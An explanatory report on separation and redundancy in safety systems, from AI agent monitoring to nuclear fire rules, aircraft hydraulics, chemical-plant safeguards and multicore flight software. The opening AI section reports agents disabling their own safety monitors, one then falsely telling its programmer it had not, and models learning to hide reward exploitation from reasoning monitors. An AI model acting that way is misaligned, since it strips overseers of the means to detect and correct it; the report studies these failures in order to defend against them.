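A safer default is to stop the agent unless someone dismisses the alarm. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. In the invented example, suppose the responder's 10% failure rate is made up of 7 percentage points from not responding and 3 from wrongly dismissing a genuine alarm. A prompt automatic stop would remove the 7 points and cut the overall failure rate from 15.4% to 8.8%. But the waiting period counts towards the time condition, so 30 minutes would be too long for any failure that does its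 damage in five minutes.

### Stops that cause damage

Automatic stops can themselves cause harm. If the company stops the coding agent halfway through reorganising a database, some records may be in the new form and some in the old, and the damage may appear only when another program tries to read them. A later sign of this harm is that staff hesitate to use the stop or ask for their projects to be exempt from it.

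Suppose a mistaken stop costs $2,000 in lost work and a theft costs $1 million. Stopping the agent at every alarm is then worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 500 is genuine. But with 100 false alarms a day, this policy would cost $200,000 a day, and somebody would soon disable it.

Making each stop cheaper is often better than making fewer stops. If the company can pause the agent, keep its work intact and resume it later, a mistaken stop might cost $20. The company could then pause the agent before assessing the alarm. The assessment would no longer count towards the time condition, because the agent would be idle during it.

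Some jobs can't pause safely, and a program that the agent has already started may keep running after the agent is paused. In these cases, the responder could first cut off outside connections, which prevents theft without interrupting work inside the cluster. That wouldn't help if the agent were corrupting research data, so the right way to stop the agent depends on the type of harm.

### Detectors that the failure disables

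A failure can go unnoticed when the failing agent disables the monitor that should detect it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from internal coding jobs at OpenAI. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the security team while fixing a testing system. A user had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it applied this instruction to the alerts too. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

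OpenAI also found several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. It said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was still trying to determine whether the models had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. The answer matters for training future models, but the immediate remedy in either case is to deny agents permission to change their own monitoring.

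A disabled monitor produces no alarms, so the agent appears to be behaving well. The company can check for this by comparing a list of all running agents with a list of those whose transcripts have reached the monitor. Any agent that appears only on the first list needs investigation. The gap in OpenAI's Codex monitoring lasted from May to July, and regular checks of this kind might have revealed it sooner.

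The comparison shouldn't depend on the agent's own software, so the inference engine is a good place for it. OpenAI already checks continuously for models running outside Control Room. A company could also have the engine refuse requests from any agent whose monitor isn't receiving records. Removing the monitor would then stop the agent, although a fault in the monitoring would stop harmless agents too.

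These checks confirm only that the monitor receives records. To test whether it can detect harmful behaviour in them, the company can insert a known harmful transcript each day and see whether an alarm reaches the responder. It should vary the examples, since a monitor that detects one familiar theft may have stopped detecting others.

Training a model can weaken a monitor that reads its reasoning, even if the monitor itself doesn't change. If the model earns a lower reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI has observed agents that continued to exploit their rewards while keeping this out of their written reasoning. It also says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

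To remove one incentive for a model to hide misconduct, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged when a training example triggers a misalignment monitor, and keeps the example in training. But if the misconduct helped the model earn its reward, training may reinforce the misconduct. OpenAI then has to correct the behaviour another way, for example by changing the task so that cheating no longer increases the reward.

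## Nuclear rules for redundant equipment that cannot be fully separated

Nuclear plants have long had to combine incomplete separation with active mitigation, because two sets of safety equipment that are meant to back each other up often have to share rooms and cable routes. In 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a fire rule in response to one accident. The rule specifies, in feet and hours, how much separation a plant needs and what it must add if it has less.

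### The Browns Ferry fire

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame lit the foam that sealed the gap, and the fire spread along the cables into the reactor building. According to the NRC's *Implementation of Fire Protection Requirements (Generic Letter No. 86-10)* (1986), a guidance letter to reactor owners, the fire damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables and left some core cooling systems temporarily unavailable.

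The fire could disable the pumps without reaching them because the cables that powered and controlled them ran close together. One of the two reactors then running lost its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators had to keep the fuel covered with water from pumps meant for other jobs. Anyone who had judged the plant's redundancy by counting its pumps would have missed the risk of this common-cause failure.

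Putting the fire out was also difficult. Staff were reluctant to spray water on electrical equipment, so they used carbon dioxide and dry chemicals for hours. When they switched to water, the fire went out fairly quickly.

An NRC review group found serious design inadequacies at the plant and made more than fifty recommendations for existing plants. The NRC first issued these as guidelines, and by early 1980 most plants had adopted most of them. But several owners rejected some, including those on fire brigades, water supplies and alternative ways to shut down a reactor. The NRC therefore turned the disputed points into a binding rule.

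### Distances and fire ratings in Appendix R

That rule is *Appendix R to Part 50* of the NRC's regulations, which covers plants that were operating before 1 January 1979. Its Section III.G, on protecting a plant's ability to shut down safely, applied even where the NRC had already approved a different arrangement. In a separate decision, the NRC required newer plants to meet Section III.G too.

A *train* is a set of equipment that can perform a safety function by itself, and plants usually have at least two for each important function. Appendix R limits the damage that a single fire may do to them:

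- For hot shutdown, in which the nuclear reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot and under pressure, the fire must leave one train undamaged.
- For cold shutdown, in which the reactor has cooled down, the fire may damage both trains as long as staff can repair one within 72 hours using what they have on site.
- For equipment that the plant needs only after some other accident, such as a burst pipe, the fire may disable both trains.

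The requirements are strictest for the equipment that the plant needs first. They allow weaker separation only where the reactor can wait three days for a repair.

A *fire area* is a part of the plant with boundaries strong enough to contain its likely fires. If cables or equipment from both hot-shutdown trains are in the same fire area, Section III.G requires the owner to use one of the methods in this table. The containment is the strong structure around the reactor, and some plants fill theirs with an inert gas so that nothing can burn.

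| Protection for the two trains | Must the plant add fire detectors and automatic suppression? | Where the rule allows it |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier between them with a three-hour fire rating | No | Outside containment, or inside one without inert gas |
| More than 20 feet (6 metres) between them, with nothing in the gap that could burn | Yes | The same |
| A barrier around one train with a one-hour rating | Yes | The same |
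| More than 20 feet between them, with nothing in the gap that could burn | No | Only inside a containment without inert gas |
| A noncombustible shield against radiant heat | No | Only inside a containment without inert gas |
| No set distance or barrier | Yes | Only inside a containment without inert gas |

The first three rows show how mitigation can compensate for weaker separation. A three-hour barrier is sufficient alone, but a plant that relies on a one-hour barrier or on distance must also have detectors and an automatic suppression system, usually sprinklers. Outside containment, detectors and sprinklers are never sufficient without one of these forms of separation.

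The NRC accepts much less protection inside a containment, so the trade-off between separation and mitigation depends on the place as well as the equipment. The NRC may accept less there because staff rarely enter a containment while the reactor is running, which gives them fewer chances to bring in something flammable or start a fire.

If an owner can't meet any of these conditions, Section III.G calls for another way to shut the reactor down that doesn't depend on the area at risk. The owner can reroute or modify existing systems (*alternative* shutdown) or build new ones (*dedicated* shutdown). For example, operators might go to a panel in another building and start a pump whose cables avoid the area. Even with this independent path, the original area still needs detectors and a fixed suppression system.

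The second path is only useful if the fire can't affect it indirectly. The NRC prefers it to be outside the fire area. If an owner can only separate the path by room, it must be physically and electrically independent of the room at risk. The owner also has to consider smoke, heat, flooding, shared ventilation and shared drains, any of which could disable the equipment or drive away the people who operate it.

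Section III.G also covers some wires that have no safety function. When insulation burns away, a live wire can touch another and send power where it shouldn't go. This is called a *hot short*, and it could close a valve that needs to stay open. An owner who traced only the safety equipment's cables would miss such wires, so the rule includes any circuit whose damage could stop a train or make it malfunction.

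The 20-foot distance is less scientific than it may look. The NRC first proposed 50 feet, then reduced it to 20 in the final rule and described the result as more flexible. A fire can cross 20 feet, particularly if someone leaves packing material in the gap. The rule relies on the gap staying empty and on sprinklers controlling the fire before it spreads. Appendix R separately requires controls on the combustible materials that staff bring in.

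### Making the suppression dependable

Crediting sprinklers does little good if the fire can disable them or they have no water, so Appendix R also requires independence in the firefighting equipment. A plant needs two water supplies, separated so that a failure in one doesn't cause the other to fail, and each must be able to meet the largest expected demand for two hours. Fire detectors must work with or without grid power.

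Some plants keep firefighting water in tanks that also serve other purposes. These plants must use a dedicated tank or a physical device to reserve enough water for a fire. One such device is a vertical pipe that stops other users from drawing the water below a certain level. A lock on the outlet valve isn't acceptable as the only protection because it depends on people following the procedure.

A fire brigade of at least five people on each shift backs up the automatic equipment. The shift supervisor can't be a member, presumably because the supervisor has to oversee the reactor. Each shift's brigade must hold a drill at least every three months, and at least one drill a year must be unannounced. The drill scenario assumes that automatic suppression has failed. Every three years, people from outside the company must assess one of the unannounced drills. These rules on water and brigades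 apply to fewer plants than Section III.G does, because they bind only those pre-1979 plants whose equivalent arrangements the NRC had not already approved.

Suppression can also do damage. Water from a sprinkler may short-circuit a pump that the fire never reached, and a pipe can burst when there is no fire. The NRC counts harm from suppression systems as fire damage, whether they operate normally or by mistake, so a train ruined by sprinklers doesn't count as having survived the fire. Where suppression might damage both trains, Section III.G again calls for an independent means of shutdown.

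Sprinklers don't always have to cover the whole area. If coverage is partial, a fire protection engineer must evaluate whether it is adequate for the hazards there, with help from a systems engineer if necessary. The owner doesn't have to submit this evaluation for approval but must keep it for NRC audits. If the area has no detectors or no suppression at all, the owner must request an exemption instead.

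The NRC had reason to insist on written evaluations, because its early inspections under Appendix R found that owners had made significant errors in applying the rule. It wanted the assumptions stated clearly at the start of each evaluation, so that someone who had not worked on the evaluation could check it.

*Engineering Justification for Non-Standard Placement of Automatic Sprinklers* (Dungan, O'Laughlin and Wahl, 1985), a report for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, is an example of such reasoning, although it concerns the position of the sprinklers instead of partial coverage. Pipes and cable trays filled the space below the corridor ceilings, so the builders put the sprinklers 6 to 8 feet above the floor instead of within a foot of the ceiling, as the usual standard required. Dungan, O'Laughlin and Wahl argued that the lower position was at least as good. The sprinklers were designed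 to open at 212 °F (100 °C), whereas the cables overhead would not ignite by themselves below about 1,100 °F (about 590 °C). Water from the lower sprinklers would also reach a fire on the floor without hitting the pipes first.

The argument is reasonable for a fire that starts on the floor. But it depends on an assumption, which Dungan and colleagues call critical, that an electrical fault could not start a fire that spread along this type of cable. They also lacked some test data for the actual sprinklers and cables, so they used results from similar ones. Because they state these limits openly, a reviewer can see which new evidence would undermine the argument. A fire that began among the cables, as at Browns Ferry, would be a different case, although the plant in the report had extra water nozzles beside its larger groups of cable trays.

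### Thermo-Lag and the fire watches

Fire barriers can fail too, even though they have no moving parts. A barrier's rating comes from a furnace test, in which the side away from the fire must not warm by more than 250 °F (139 °C) during the rated time. From a typical starting temperature, the limit is 325 °F (163 °C). The NRC applied this limit to the wraps that protect cable trays, reasoning that it would prevent damage to a cable that begins to degrade at 450 °F (232 °C).

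The owners of dozens of American reactors enclosed cables in Thermo-Lag 330-1, a fire-resistant material, to obtain a one-hour or three-hour fire rating. They and the NRC relied on these barriers for years. In June 1992, the owner of Comanche Peak had full-size samples tested, and some of the protected cable trays and conduits failed. The NRC warned other plants in Bulletin 92-01 that month and widened the warning after further tests that summer.

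An NRC review team concluded that the material's fire ratings were indeterminate, meaning the existing tests didn't establish how long it would withstand a fire. It also found that some owners had not properly checked whether the test results applied to what they had installed. The same material can pass a test in one arrangement and fail in another, because a wide tray, a small conduit and a badly sealed joint behave differently in a fire.

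How much protection the failure removed depended on which method a plant had chosen. Where Thermo-Lag served as a one-hour barrier, the area was also supposed to have detectors and sprinklers. Where it served as a three-hour barrier, Section III.G required neither, so the plant might have been relying on the barrier alone, with no automatic protection if it failed.

The product was also a shared cause of failure across the industry. Owners who had never shared designs could have the same weakness because they had bought the same material and relied on the same tests.

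While owners repaired or replaced their barriers, they had to use compensatory measures. The usual one was a *fire watch*, a person who stays in an area or patrols it regularly to look for fire. Some plants kept fire watches for years.

A patrol gives less protection than a barrier. If someone checks a room every hour, a fire that starts just after she leaves can burn for almost an hour before she returns, about as long as the missing one-hour barrier was supposed to last. Working detectors would give an earlier warning, but they wouldn't hold back the fire until the fire brigade arrived. A continuous watch is better, but it is expensive, and the work is so dull that people become less attentive.

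The NRC had already accepted in 1986 that owners could temporarily change a fire protection feature for maintenance or modification if they put compensatory measures in place. Owners who wanted more time to comply with Appendix R also needed adequate interim measures, and had to show that they had worked quickly and that the delay was beyond their control. Without a firm deadline, a compensatory measure can easily become permanent. The NRC had expected the work to be complete by about the end of 1985, but some owners asked for extensions to 1990 or beyond.

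### Exemptions and the performance-based alternative

Owners who could not meet a requirement, or thought it pointless, could request an exemption. Under the original procedure, an owner could argue that a fire protection feature would not make the plant safer, or might make it less safe overall. For the separation requirements, the owner had to provide reasonable assurance that one train would still work during and after a fire. These exemptions apply to pre-1979 plants. For newer plants, the NRC evaluates departures from its fire guidance as part of its safety review.

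An exemption therefore changes the method but keeps the goal. This makes sense for an old building, where a wall in the required place might block access to a valve. But each exemption needs its own argument, and a plant with many exemptions can be hard to assess as a whole.

Since 2004, the NRC has also allowed owners of light-water reactors, the most common type in the United States, to adopt NFPA 805, a standard written by the National Fire Protection Association. With the NRC's approval, a pre-1979 plant can use it instead of Appendix R, and a newer plant can use it instead of the fire conditions in its licence.

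NFPA 805 sets a performance goal that at least one way of shutting down and cooling the reactor must survive a fire. In each area, the owner can meet this goal by following fixed separation requirements much like those in Section III.G, or by using fire modelling or a risk calculation to show that a different arrangement is good enough. An owner who uses a risk calculation must also maintain defence in depth and safety margins.

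Suppose the cables of two trains run 15 feet apart in a room with sprinklers, which fails the 20-foot requirement. The plant's engineers estimate that:

- a serious fire starts in the room once in 1,000 years;
- the sprinklers fail to control 5% of such fires;
- one in five uncontrolled fires damages both trains.

The plant then loses both trains to a fire in this room about once in 100,000 years (0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 per year). Without sprinklers, the figure would be once in 5,000 years. The NRC might accept this result, or the owner might find it cheap enough to wrap one set of cables and not have to defend the calculation.

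These invented figures also show why compensatory measures matter. If the sprinklers are out of service for 30 days of maintenance each year and nobody takes any other precaution, they fail to control about 13% of fires. The plant would then lose both trains about once in 39,000 years, roughly two and a half times as often as it would without the outage.

The fixed rule is easier to check. The NRC explains that an owner who meets one of the standard options doesn't need further analysis. An inspector can measure whether two cables are 20 feet apart, but not the chance that sprinklers will control a fire. But under the fixed rule, a gap of 21 feet can pass while one of 19 feet fails, even though the difference in risk is tiny. An owner who calculates the risk can spend money on the rooms where it would do the most good, provided the estimates are sound.

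The sprinklers' 5% failure rate is the number most likely to cause problems. As with the coding agent's alarms, the rate has to be measured on the cases that matter. Here, those are fires large enough to threaten both trains, including fires whose cause also disables the sprinklers' pump. Thermo-Lag was a problem for calculations as much as for fixed rules, because both would have used the barrier's supposed rating.

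### What protection and control systems may share

The fire rules concern two trains that do the same job. Criterion 24 of the General Design Criteria, the NRC's basic design requirements in *Appendix A to Part 50*, concerns the separation between the system that runs a reactor and the system that stops it when something goes wrong. These two systems correspond roughly to an AI agent and its oversight layers.

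The criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those the NRC had already permitted, and serve as guidance for other types of plant. The NRC doesn't apply them to plants with construction permits issued before 21 May 1971, but a separate rule requires every operating plant to have a fire protection plan that satisfies Criterion 3, which covers fire.

Criterion 24 permits limited sharing between the control system and the protection system. If any single part of the control system fails, or if a shared part fails or is out for maintenance, the remaining equipment must still meet all the protection system's requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. This means it must still be able to cope with another failure.

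Suppose the protection system shuts down a reactor when at least two pressure sensors give a high reading, and the control system also uses one of these sensors to regulate the pressure. If that sensor sticks at a low value, the control system wrongly raises the pressure. The sensor also can't give the high reading that would count toward a shutdown, so the same fault creates the danger and weakens the protection against it.

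With three sensors, two good ones remain, and both must work to stop the reactor. One more failure would prevent the shutdown, so this arrangement doesn't meet the criterion. With four sensors, three good ones remain, so the system can lose another and still have the two it needs. The designer could also keep three sensors for protection and give the control system its own fourth sensor, which uses the same number of sensors without sharing any.

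Several neighbouring criteria support this one by requiring that no single failure can disable the protection system and that staff can test its channels separately while the reactor is running. The system should go to a safe state if it loses power or is disconnected, and designers should use diversity as far as is practical.

Appendix A treats several failures with one origin as a single failure, so a fire that burns the cables of four channels counts as one. It also describes its criteria as incomplete. The matters left for further development include the possibility that redundant parts of a protection system will fail together for systematic reasons, such as a shared design fault. Designers must still consider such failures, but Criterion 24 doesn't give them a number or a method.

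The criteria also tolerate some sharing outside the protection system. A plant needs two physically independent electrical connections to the grid, but both may pass through one switchyard. As with alternative shutdown, this sharing is acceptable because the plant must also have a separate path, in this case on-site power supplies that are sufficient if the grid connection fails.

### The NRC's revisions of 2025 and 2026

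Section III.G and Criterion 24 still had the wording described here in late August 2026, but the NRC is rewriting many of its rules. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision in May 2025 through Executive Order 14300, and the NRC's main proposal for reactors followed on 1 July 2026. The 553-page proposal contains 17 separate measures, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

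The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists no change to Appendix R or to the text of Criterion 24 in its summary of major provisions. But it would let applicants deviate from any of the General Design Criteria without an exemption, as long as they justified the deviation in their application.

A second change would let owners and applicants propose risk-based alternatives to fixed acceptance criteria throughout the main reactor regulations. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides from an August public meeting, compares this route with an exemption. Owners would not have to show special circumstances, as they do for an exemption. But the alternative would have to provide the same level of safety as the original requirement, whereas an exemption only has to avoid undue risk. The 20-foot gap and three-hour fire rating in Section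 III.G look like fixed acceptance criteria, so owners might be able to use this route for them as well.

The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, broadly support the proposal. Their *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) notes that designs would still need adequate defence in depth and sufficient safety margins. It also warns that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally create new vulnerabilities, and that making so many changes so quickly could leave contradictions between them. This concern applies particularly to separation rules, because small exceptions can erode them, just as they erode the coding agent's safeguards.

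Some related changes are already final. Since 29 April 2026, the NRC has been able to grant exemptions from fire protection requirements without preparing an environmental assessment, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. The safety requirements did not change. New plants can also seek licenses under Part 53, which the NRC approved in March 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that Part 53 is voluntary and makes risk calculations much more central than the older regulations do.

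The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes to adopt a newer edition of the industry's design criteria for electrical safety systems.

In August, the NRC estimated that it would publish the final version of the main proposal in December 2026, but its chairman had earlier told POWER that the commissioners might not review it until early 2027. In October, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reported that a narrower rule, on using data from government demonstration reactors, was the first major reactor change to become final under the order. Until the main proposal becomes final, an owner who wants to depart from Criterion 24 needs an exemption.

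## Aircraft, chemical plants and shared processors

An aircraft has no room for the 20-foot gaps in the NRC's fire rule, so its designers use smaller distances and need another form of protection where even those won't fit. Chemical engineers usually have more space, but they have to decide how much credit to give a safeguard that shares a sensor or controller with the equipment it protects. Programs in a flight computer may have almost no physical separation, because several can run on one chip.

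### The minimum distance between an aircraft's systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires designers of large aircraft to separate redundant systems by a minimum distance, "except where impracticable", to stop one bomb from disabling both. The requirement covers systems that the aircraft needs to keep flying and land. Where designers can't separate them, they must take other precautions "to maximize the survivability of those systems". The rule, section 25.795(c)(2) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to aircraft designed for more than 60 passengers or for a take-off weight above 100,000 pounds (about 45 tonnes).

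The rule defines the distance as the diameter of a sphere, which must be able to pass between any parts of the two systems. The FAA's *Survivability of Systems* (2008), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply, gives the formula:

D = 2√(H/π), where H = A × (A/6240 + 0.024)

A is the largest cross-sectional area of the pressurised fuselage, in square feet. H is the area of the hole that designers must already assume when planning for a sudden loss of cabin pressure, and D is the diameter, in feet, of a round hole of that area. For a fuselage 12 feet across, D is about 2.5 feet (75 cm). The rule caps D at 5.05 feet (1.54 metres), and a fuselage slightly more than 19 feet across would reach that cap.

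A bomb is just as powerful in a small aircraft, so the formula partly reflects how far apart designers can place systems. The FAA explains that systems take up a smaller share of the space in a larger aircraft, which leaves more room to separate them.

The FAA lists the flight deck, the electronics bays and the tapering rear fuselage as places too cramped for the full separation distance. Designers still have to separate systems there as far as they can, for example by putting one of a redundant pair in the part of the electronics bay furthest from the passengers and cargo. A blast shield may be useful in that bay, but the FAA does not accept it as a substitute for separation.

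If separation is not feasible, the designer protects one of the two systems, choosing the more capable one if they differ. The protection must withstand a half-inch aluminium ball travelling at 430 feet (131 metres) per second, and an aluminium plate 0.09 inches (2.3 mm) thick is enough. The system should also survive a six-inch shift in its supporting structure, so it may need flexible mountings.

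A shield should be only as large as it needs to be to stop fragments. FAA tests found that blast pressure did not affect the systems, and that trying to block it would probably increase the damage.

Other rules cover other hazards, including engine debris and faulty wiring, and a design that complies with one rule may not comply with the rest. The FAA doesn't apply the bomb rule's separation distance to the tail surfaces or the wing roots. United Airlines Flight 232 lost its hydraulic systems through damage to its tail, 19 years before the bomb rule existed.

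### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart in cruise flight over Iowa. According to *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, 111 of the 296 people aboard died.

The DC-10's pilots needed hydraulic pressure to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, because the aircraft had no manual backup. It had three hydraulic systems, each with its own fluid and powered by a different engine. One working system was enough to fly and land.

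Douglas, the manufacturer, had also separated the pipes. According to the NTSB's full accident report, published online by the FAA (2022), system 1 ran along the left side of the fuselage and system 3 along the right, while system 2 stayed towards the rear. Douglas had kept system 3's pipes out of the rearmost section of the tail to reduce their exposure to debris from the tail engine.

All three systems still had to reach the tail to move the elevators and rudder. When the engine's fan disk split, fragments cut the pipes of systems 1 and 3 in the right horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on that side of the tail. System 2's main pumps were attached to the failed engine, and parts of that system tore away with it. Investigators recorded 79 punctures in the horizontal stabilisers.

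The damage was confined to the tail, but fluid that the wings needed drained out through the breaks there, and about a minute after the engine failed, the control surfaces had stopped responding. All three fluid reservoirs survived the crash intact but empty. The engine failure was a common cause that broke all three systems, and within each system the leak then cascaded to parts that the debris had not hit.

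The backup pumps protected against a loss of power, but they could not help because they needed fluid too. One set could pass power from one hydraulic system to another, and a generator driven by the airflow could run another pump.

The crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, and each change could take up to 40 seconds to have its full effect. They reached the airport at Sioux City 44 minutes after the engine failed, but the aircraft broke up on landing. The NTSB had other DC-10 pilots try the same task in a simulator and concluded that training could not have prepared a crew to land safely.

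No procedure existed for losing all three hydraulic systems because Douglas, the FAA and United had considered this too unlikely to need one. On 1 July 1970, Douglas had told the FAA that the chance of one engine's failure damaging other engines or systems was "extremely remote", and the FAA accepted this assessment on 17 July. The accident report concludes that Douglas should have protected the hydraulics better and that the FAA's certification requirements should have given more weight to random engine debris. It also notes that the FAA published no detailed guidance on the problem until March 1988.

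### Limiting the loss of fluid

The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems of the same kind, such as a fourth. A fourth system helped in only one of two earlier accidents described in its report. In 1981, engine debris disabled three of the four hydraulic systems on a Lockheed L-1011, which landed safely on the fourth. In 1985, a failed pressure bulkhead led to the loss of all four on a Boeing 747 in Japan, and more than 500 people died. The NTSB recommended research into backup controls that draw their power from a different source.

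Existing DC-10s needed something sooner. Douglas could not keep every hydraulic pipe out of the tail, so it developed a way to stop a break there from draining system 3:

1. A switch in the system's reservoir detects that the fluid has fallen below a set level.
2. An electric valve ahead of the horizontal stabiliser closes the supply pipe, while a one-way valve stops fluid from escaping through the return pipe.
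3. A light in the cockpit tells the crew that the valve has closed.

The valve shuts off the part of system 3 beyond it to save the rest. The crew can still bank the aircraft with some of the ailerons, and can raise or lower the nose by moving the stabiliser at half its usual speed. Tests in simulators, and in real aircraft at a safe altitude, showed that this gave limited but acceptable control.

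This active mitigation works only if the valve closes while enough fluid remains, and it depends on the reservoir switch and on electrical power.

In July 1990, the FAA gave airlines 12 months to install the valve on every DC-10. Aircraft with the same type of engine as Flight 232 needed protection within six months, but their owners could use hydraulic fuses until the valve was ready. These fuses shut off a pipe when more than 15 gallons (57 litres) a minute flow through it. They can miss a slower leak, for instance if the debris that breaks the pipe also pinches it. The fuses were a compensatory measure with a firm deadline, unlike some fire watches at nuclear plants.

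A drawback of the valve is that a small leak in system 3 can close it while systems 1 and 2 are working normally, which removes one source of power from the tail. The cockpit light at least ensures the crew know they have less redundancy than usual.

### Designing for an engine that will fail

The FAA's *Design Considerations for Minimizing Hazards Caused by Uncontained Turbine Engine* (AC 20-128A, 1997) tells designers to assume that an engine's rotating parts will break loose. Between 1962 and 1989, fragments escaped from commercial aircraft engines 676 times, about once every 1.6 million engine hours. Fifteen of these events led to a crash landing, critical injuries, deaths or the loss of the aircraft. The causes were so varied, from bird strikes to maintenance errors, that the FAA doubted designers could anticipate them all.

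The regulations similarly exempt the effects of escaping rotor fragments from the usual requirement that catastrophic system failures be extremely improbable (section 25.901(c)). Section 25.903(d)(1) instead requires design precautions "to minimize the hazards to the airplane".

AC 20-128A gives an order of preference for these precautions. Designers should put critical components outside the path of the debris if possible. If a component has to be in the path, they should duplicate it and separate the copies, or protect it with a shield or the aircraft's own structure. Any essential hydraulic supply in the path should have a way to isolate the fluid needed to control the aircraft. This kind of protection, which the DC-10 received only after the accident, should therefore be part of new designs from the start.

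Once designers have taken every practical precaution, they calculate the remaining risk. They draw the paths that fragments could take, work out which combinations of damage would be catastrophic, and compare the results with these goals:

- If one-third of a disk breaks loose and flies out within 3 degrees of the plane in which it was spinning, the chance of a catastrophe should be at most 1 in 20.
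- For a smaller piece that flies out within 5 degrees of that plane, the chance should be at most 1 in 40.
- If three one-third pieces fly out in random directions, the chance that they destroy duplicated systems and cause a catastrophe should be at most 1 in 10. This goal applies only when every copy of a system has some part close to the engine.

The goals apply after the failure has happened, so a manufacturer can't meet them by arguing that the engine hardly ever fails. This rules out the sort of argument Douglas made in 1970. But the FAA accepts that an aircraft's size or layout may make any of the goals impractical, so a designer who has done everything practical can comply even if the design misses a goal.

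The calculation's accuracy also depends on its assumptions about the debris. The NTSB criticised the 1988 version of the guidance for assuming that a disk would break into three pieces and that only one would hit the aircraft. Flight 232's disk broke into two main pieces, and the damage did not match the predicted pattern. The 1997 version covers three pieces at once, but each is still a third of the disk. An advisory committee found shortcomings in the existing precautions, so the FAA (2001) asked it to propose further ones.

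### Which safeguards count in a chemical plant

A chemical plant's *basic process control system* keeps levels, temperatures and pressures in their normal range. A separate *safety instrumented system* shuts equipment down when normal control fails, much like a nuclear reactor's protection system.

IEC 61511 is the international standard for these safety systems. Engineers often apply it together with *layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA), a method that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry group, described in a 2001 book. The method has five steps:

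1. Choose one accident and one event that could start it.
2. Estimate how often that event happens.
3. List the safeguards that could prevent the accident, and keep only the independent ones.
4. Multiply the event's frequency by each remaining safeguard's probability of failure on demand.
5. Compare the result with the frequency that the company is willing to tolerate.

To count in step 3, a safeguard must be able to prevent the accident by itself. It must not depend on whatever started the accident or on another safeguard on the list, and the company must be able to check that it works. A safeguard that fails these tests may still be worth having, but it gets no credit in the calculation.

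Control systems often contain safeguards, such as a program that closes a valve when a tank is nearly full. Clause 9.3 of IEC 61511-1 limits the credit for each safeguard to a tenfold reduction in risk, or a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. A company that wants more credit has to design and manage the control system to the full standard. Otherwise, it can claim only one such safeguard if the control system started the accident, or two if something else did. Each must also be sufficiently separate from the initial failure and from the other. Many LOPA practitioners are stricter and give no credit to a control system that started the accident.

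The limit is crude, since even a company with excellent test results for one of these safeguards can't claim more than a tenfold reduction in risk. But without the limit, five software checks in the same controller could appear to reduce it 100,000-fold, even though one fault in the controller might disable all five.

Another clause of the standard, 11.2.10, covers shared devices. If a sensor's failure would upset the control system and so create a need for the safety function, the safety function must not rely on that sensor too, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The shared pressure sensor under the NRC's Criterion 24 poses the same problem.

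### A tank with a shared sensor

Suppose a control system keeps a tank of flammable liquid from overflowing. It fails dangerously once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. In 40% of these failures, the level sensor reads too low, and in the rest a valve sticks or the controller fails. The tank has two safeguards. An operator who hears a high-level alarm fails to stop the flow 10% of the time, and an automatic trip fails 1% of the time.

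| Arrangement | Overflows a year after a sensor failure | Overflows a year after other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, alarm and trip each have their own sensor | 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00004 | 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00006 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Control and alarm share a sensor | 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 | 0.00006 | Once in about 2,200 years |
| All three share a sensor | 0.04 | 0.00006 | Once in about 25 years |

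When the control system, alarm and trip share one sensor, the tank overflows 400 times as often. If that sensor reads too low, the control system keeps filling the tank, and neither the alarm nor the trip activates. An analyst who overlooked the shared sensor and multiplied the three figures would still report one overflow in 10,000 years.

The strict version of LOPA would give the alarm no credit in the middle row, so the estimate would be one overflow in 1,000 years. This is too pessimistic, because the alarm would still work when a valve sticks. But the analyst wouldn't need to know what share of failures come from the sensor, which many companies could only guess.

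Separate sensors don't guarantee independence either. If 5% of sensor failures came from sludge blocking all three at once, a split like the one in the beta-factor model, the tank would overflow about once in 480 years. Using different types of sensor, such as a float and a radar gauge, would reduce this risk.

### Flight software on one chip

Each core in a multi-core processor can run its own program, but the cores usually share memory and the connections to it. A busy program on one core can therefore slow down a program on another without changing any of its data. In flight, a correct command that arrives too late may be as harmful as a wrong one.

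The FAA published AC 20-193, its guidance on using multicore processors in aircraft, in January 2024, after European regulators had issued matching guidance. It is the closest precedent for a monitor that shares hardware with the AI system it watches. The guidance allows programs to share a chip and sets out what developers must show before anyone relies on the result, whereas the rules on bombs and engine debris start with physical separation.

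The central idea is the *interference channel*, a property of the hardware or its basic software through which one program can affect another. Examples include a shared cache (a small, fast memory), the main memory controller and the links between cores. Developers have to identify these channels, mitigate the interference and verify that the mitigation works. They must also allocate resources among the programs and confirm that the combined demand stays within the chip's capacity.

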